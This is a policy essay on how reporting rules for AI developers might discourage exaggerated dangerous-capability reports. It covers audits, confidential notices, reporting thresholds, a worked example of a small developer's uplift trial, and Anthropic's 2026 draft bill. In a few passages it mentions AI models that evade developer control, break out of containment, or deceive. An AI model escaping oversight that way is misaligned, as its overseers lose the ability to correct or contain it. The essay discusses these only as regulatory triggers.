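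The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices is poorly suited to policing overstated capability reports. NDTV's *When Must AI Firms Report Dangerous Incidents* discusses that power as it applies to hidden weaknesses and false claims about safeguards. The commission might also pursue a developer that sold a model by exaggerating its hacking skill, because customers would have paid for an ability they didn't get. But an overstated confidential report misleads officials rather than customers, so it would give the commission little basis for a case.

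Federal criminal law forbids knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency, whether the statement exaggerates danger or safety. The law would cover an invented trial result in a report to the Commerce Department, but generally not in a report sent only to a state. It would be harder to use against a report that gave nine true successes but left out the comparison group. Deliberately concealing a fact can also be a crime, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would forbid developers to omit a material fact from certain certifications, and a reporting law could impose the same duty by requiring developers to list every trial.

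## Reporting procedures that remove the reward for filing

Lawmakers can also change reporting procedures so that filing alone brings a developer no publicity, no new rule and no advantage over rivals. This would complement audits, which catch exaggeration only after officials have read the report and do nothing about accurate reports of weak evidence.

### A confidential notice before any verdict

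In the simplest version, a developer sends officials a brief notice once a low threshold is met. Until independent testers have checked the claim, officials keep the notice secret, and nobody announces the danger or drafts a rule because of it.

Under the filing rule, rewarding only confirmed reports should discourage weak claims. A developer that gained $3 million from every report and paid $2 million to file one would file everything. If only confirmed reports brought the $3 million, a claim with a 25% chance of being true would bring an expected $750,000, less than the cost of filing. The developer would need to be at least 67% sure of a claim to file it for the benefit alone.

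The most detailed proposal of this kind is the clearing-house in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien and five co-authors. It is loosely based on a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. Some finders would have to report, and others could volunteer. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies that can act on them, which would form working groups, each with a lead agency.

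The coordinator protects the defenders from defensive over-reporting by not passing on weak notices, but someone still has to sort the notices. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, which takes American reports of child sexual abuse material, as a system that has had trouble managing what it receives.

The clearing-house also needs reliable tests, a problem its designers say they don't try to solve. They assume that methods exist and will improve, but they ask Congress to fund the government's AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, so that agencies can run their own evaluations or take part in the companies'. Without that money, unverified notices would pile up in secret and help nobody.

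Secrecy must be more reliable when a notice is cheap to file. If a short notice costs $10,000 and publicity is worth $3 million, any chance of a leak above 1 in 300 makes an empty notice profitable. Moran's bill, which would send every report to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, would be hard to combine with keeping reports secret.

A company can also publish its warning in a blog post instead of leaking it. Every recorded warning from an AI developer reached the public this way, and a confidential filing system would not have stopped any of them. Banning such posts could silence a true warning. Officials can instead say publicly that they haven't verified a claim, and refuse to cite it in support of a rule until they have.

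### Separate thresholds for separate steps

A low threshold for filing notices is tolerable only if higher thresholds govern what happens after a notice is filed. Experts seem to like this idea. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 were from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale.

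They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. One type might be used to decide whether a model needs closer scrutiny, another whether it needs more safeguards, and a third whether the developer may release it. They also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone. They disagreed about how many levels each type should have and how to justify any particular one.

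One survey result counts against a confidential procedure. Most participants thought that a company whose model passes a threshold should say so publicly as well as inform key stakeholders. A procedure could allow for both if the company filed a confidential first notice at a separate trigger, well below the danger threshold, and went public once a test confirmed that the model had passed the danger threshold. But the survey didn't ask about that arrangement.

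The results are a rough guide to expert opinion. More than half of those invited didn't take part, and answers fell from about 160 for the first statements to about 113 for the last. Schuett and colleagues admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also reflects the usual focus on underreporting, since its list of seven possible difficulties with thresholds included companies downplaying risks but not exaggerating them.

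### Sharing reports with rivals and outside experts

A clearing-house decides which officials see a report. Kolt and colleagues, in a scheme also from 2024, propose sharing some information with other developers and independent experts too. Only government would receive plans for training runs and other commercially sensitive details. Government, developers and experts would all receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results, near misses and safeguards.

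Developers would get this information only if they contributed some themselves, which would give them a reason to join. The rule would also discourage exaggeration, because a company that inflated a result would have to show it to competitors who might have run the same test.

But reciprocity itself rewards filing. Merrow could file a thin report about its 40 volunteers and receive its much larger rivals' test results in return. The scheme would need a minimum standard for contributions, such as complete data from at least one required trial.

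Under the proposal, the officials who receive the reports must also be able to keep secrets, understand the evidence, act on it and stay impartial. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" for governments. They suggest that specialist agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, whereas O'Brien's group wants one coordinator to receive everything first. A single coordinator could more easily notice if a developer sent an alarming report to one agency and a mild one to another. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were employed, so the scheme comes partly from the industry it would govern.

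### Fixed dates and a standard form

If every developer files on the same four dates a year, the fact that one has filed isn't evidence of danger. A head of policy can't choose to file an alarming report just before a vote, and a lawyer doesn't have to decide whether a doubtful result justifies filing.

Reporting on a fixed schedule delays warnings. If a developer discovers a danger on a random day, the next quarterly report is about six weeks away on average, and the next half-yearly report is about three months away. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic asked for a risk report at least every six months and separate reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. A similar exception for alarming test results would shorten the delay, but it would give developers back some control over timing, since they can choose when to run a trial. The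 exception should therefore apply only when a trial the agency has scheduled produces a specified result.

A standard form does for the contents what a fixed date does for the timing. For a trial like Merrow's, it would ask for:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on;
- the definition of success, and the date the developer settled it;
- the raw count of successes and failures in every group;
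- results for ordinary tools, an older model and a cheap open model;
- every other test of the same ability in the past year, including abandoned ones;
- the developer's estimate of the chance that a larger trial would confirm the result.

The form would have no box for "substantial help" or for policy recommendations. It would discourage developers from reporting nine successes and leaving out the comparison group, because an empty box for that group is easier to notice than a missing paragraph.

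The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that agreed evaluation methods are missing. A form can't supply them, so two developers could enter results on the same form that nobody can compare. O'Brien's group suggests that the federal standards agency NIST, or a body outside government, work with developers on a common language for reports, modelled on a system that sorts software flaws by how urgently each organisation needs to act. Until then, raw counts at least let an official see how a developer reached its conclusion, even if she can't rank it against another developer's.

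### Protection for honest mistakes

A developer that expects a plaintiff to quote its report in court will write as little as it can. Legal protection for good-faith reports removes that fear, but it can also shelter careless or calculating developers. Good-faith reports are easier to distinguish if the law protects the developer's conclusions but not its account of the evidence. Merrow would not be liable for wrongly reporting that its model might help novices, but it would lose its protection if it hid a trial of the model.

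Some developers would still abuse the protection, since an official has to show that a misstatement was more than a slip. The standard form helps, because a developer that signed a list of all its trials can't easily claim it forgot some of them. Vague protection would also keep some companies silent, as O'Brien's group warned.

The law can protect a developer's report without shielding the developer from liability for harm its model causes. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal rules shouldn't by itself give a developer immunity under state law. A court could refuse to treat Merrow's notice as an admission of fault and still hold Merrow liable if its model helped somebody hurt people.

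Developers also need to be able to correct or withdraw a report without a penalty, or they will defend a mistaken one. But a company could file an alarming report, wait for legislators to pass a rule in response, and then quietly withdraw the report. To discourage this, the agency should keep the original on file and send the correction to everyone who saw it. Withdrawing a report would then only mildly embarrass an honest developer, but a strategic one would lose most of what it gained unless the rule had already passed.

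### Near misses and weak signals

Odd but inconclusive test results and near misses are the reports most likely to overwhelm an agency. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues for keeping most of them out of the mandatory system. The Forum represents developers, and all of its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) could face the duties it wants to narrow.

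The Forum distinguishes formal incident reports, which the law requires after a defined event, from the continuous exchange of information among people who trust each other. It argues that broad legal triggers would hide serious reports among trivial ones, and that vague triggers would lead each company to report different things. Such triggers could also damage the voluntary exchange, because companies will stop telling each other about near misses if doing so creates a duty to report them to the government. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form requires a finished investigation.

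The last point is right, but a short first notice that the developer can update would address it. The warning about volume also matches the banks' experience. But the Forum's alternative gives officials very little information. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information on three subjects, including "capabilities of concern" such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomy. The pilot runs among the six companies, and the Forum says only that it is working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Merrow isn't a member, so nobody would receive its result. The Forum calls the first year promising and says the exchange led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe them.

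Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, would make reports of deception or loss of control mandatory even when no harm resulted. This would restrain developers that prefer to stay silent, while the Forum's proposal is aimed at lawyers who would file everything. The choice between them depends on whether companies would volunteer bad news that the law didn't require them to share, and the railways' poorly supported voluntary scheme is a discouraging precedent.

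A rule could require developers to report each quarter how many near misses they recorded, by type, and to describe the few that got past a safeguard. Developers could still describe the others through the voluntary channel. The count would be a poor measure of danger because the company with the best monitoring would report the most near misses, so officials would have to avoid ranking developers by it.

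### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It takes the most serious reports out of the developer's hands. According to CNA, it would work like this:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the outcome.
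2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. Commerce can then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend one.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a proposal under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers would also publish safety plans and reports on new models, and would report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

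*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety and civil-rights laws. The override would apply to laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including false alarms. The draft would probably override those bans too, so a federal law would need its own ban. Anthropic's June framework proposed civil penalties for false statements.

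#### The objections and the company's defence

Critics first objected that the evaluators would not be independent enough. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the rival FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

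The second objection concerns the court. The judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. He thinks the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because state courts could no longer suspend one.

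Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that fraud isn't on the list of risks. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He said the thresholds came from California law but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He added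 that the draft covers internal use and requires a report when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems. An attack like the one on Hugging Face therefore seems reportable under the draft, even though it fell far short of the threshold for blocking a model.

Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. His statement is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspensions by any other agency. In June the government used an export-control order to take two Anthropic models offline. The draft might have prevented this, depending on whether a judge would call a licensing requirement a suspension.

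Bullock was kinder to Anthropic's leaked draft bill than most of the critics. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also saw a case for weaker emergency powers if one doesn't trust the president to use them fairly.

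Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. Within days, it promised to rewrite the language on pre-emption. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, and that states be free to set stricter rules than the federal minimum, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But he published only an outline, not a new bill.

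#### Which incentives the draft removes and creates

The October draft would weaken the motive for strategic overstatement in two ways. A developer couldn't choose when to send the most serious kind of report, because the evaluator would send it. And an exaggerated claim would rarely lead to a suspension, because Commerce would have to prove its case to a judge.

Requiring a court order would also lower the expected cost of filing a candid report. Merrow's lawyer estimated a 2% chance that a report would lead to a shutdown costing $100 million, which added $2 million to the expected cost of filing. If the requirement cut that chance to 0.2%, the added cost would be $200,000. Merrow would probably be exempt, because the June framework, as Baker Botts describes it, covered only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion.

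The new problem is that the evaluator has an incentive to stay silent. Suppose it has a contract worth $10 million and expects a 50% chance of losing it if it reports an imminent risk. Reporting then costs it $5 million on average. Suppose also that the law fines evaluators $20 million for not reporting a real danger, and officials discover half of these cases. By the filing rule, the evaluator would report only if it were at least 50% sure. Banning fees that depend on the outcome doesn't help, because the developer can pay in full and hire someone else next year. The 72-hour deadline is also weak, because it starts only when the evaluator completes its assessment, and a client can delay that by asking for more tests.

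Anthropic's June framework addressed this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. The October draft has no such system, and Cimino said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assignment would also need care, because the evaluator's lawyer could over-report defensively in place of the developer's. If a report cost an evaluator only $100,000 in staff time, the same fine would lead it to report any danger it thought at least 1% likely.

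Pre-emption creates a different incentive, because a developer that would gain from a mild national law has a reason to alarm Congress enough to pass one, but not a strict one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's proposals would bring accusations that the company was locking in its dominance and using fear as marketing. The draft supports only part of that charge. A company that wanted to use alarm against its rivals would ask for a powerful regulator that could act on a warning, but the regulator in the draft could do very little without a judge. Some of the draft's critics think Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from an administration that had already shut down its best models, which fits the text better.

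### Merrow's result, from notice to decision

A staged procedure can combine the better parts of these proposals. Suppose the agency that oversees Merrow requires every covered developer to run a small uplift trial on a set date and has published the following rules in advance.

**Notice.** Any gain of 10 percentage points or more triggers a confidential notice within seven days. Merrow's gain was 20 points, so it files the standard form. The form reports nine successes out of 20 with the model and five out of 20 without it, with an interval for the gain of −9 to 49 points. The threshold is deliberately low. If a quarter of novices succeed with or without a model, about 29% of trials this small will show a gain of 10 points or more by chance. The chief scientist doesn't have to call the help substantial, and the procedure leaves the lawyer nothing to decide and the head of policy nothing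 to announce.

**Sorting.** Within two weeks, an official checks the form against Merrow's list of trials and asks for missing results. She also looks for signs of danger that would justify acting at once, such as a user already asking the model for help with a real pathogen. She finds none and orders a larger trial.

To verify the notice, independent testers recruit 400 people and spend two months on a trial whose design the agency approved beforehand. The trial costs $200,000, which comes from a levy on all covered developers, so Merrow doesn't pay more for having filed. Meanwhile, Merrow may sell access to the model through its own servers, with filters for biology, but may not publish the weights, because it couldn't recall them. Officials don't cite the notice in speeches or draft rules.

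The agency has already decided how it will interpret each possible result. It confirms the danger if the gain is at least 10 points and the 95% interval excludes zero. It closes the case if the whole interval is below 10 points.

| Successes with the model, out of 200 | Successes without it, out of 200 | Gain and 95% interval, in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 50 | 12 (3 to 21) | Confirmed: safeguards, then a public summary |
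| 58 | 50 | 4 (−5 to 13) | Undecided: extend the trial |
| 52 | 50 | 1 (−7.5 to 9.5) | Closed: Merrow updates its notice, without penalty |

If the testers get the last result, Merrow may publish its weights, the agency adds one closed case to its anonymous annual figures, and everyone who saw the notice receives the correction. If the head of policy had told a journalist about the notice in the meantime, the agency would have replied that the notice was unverified.

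The procedure is much better at confirming a large danger than at clearing a harmless model. The trial would confirm a true gain of 20 points about 98% of the time, but it would close the case on a useless model only about 60% of the time. Nearly all the remaining cases would be left undecided. Raising the closure rate to 90% would take about 800 volunteers and perhaps another $200,000.

An inconclusive trial could bring back the old incentives, because Merrow could truthfully tell a legislator that even the government's own trial hadn't ruled out the danger. The rules therefore allow only one extension, to 800 people. The agency must then decide whether Merrow may publish the weights, and give its reasons along with the figures.
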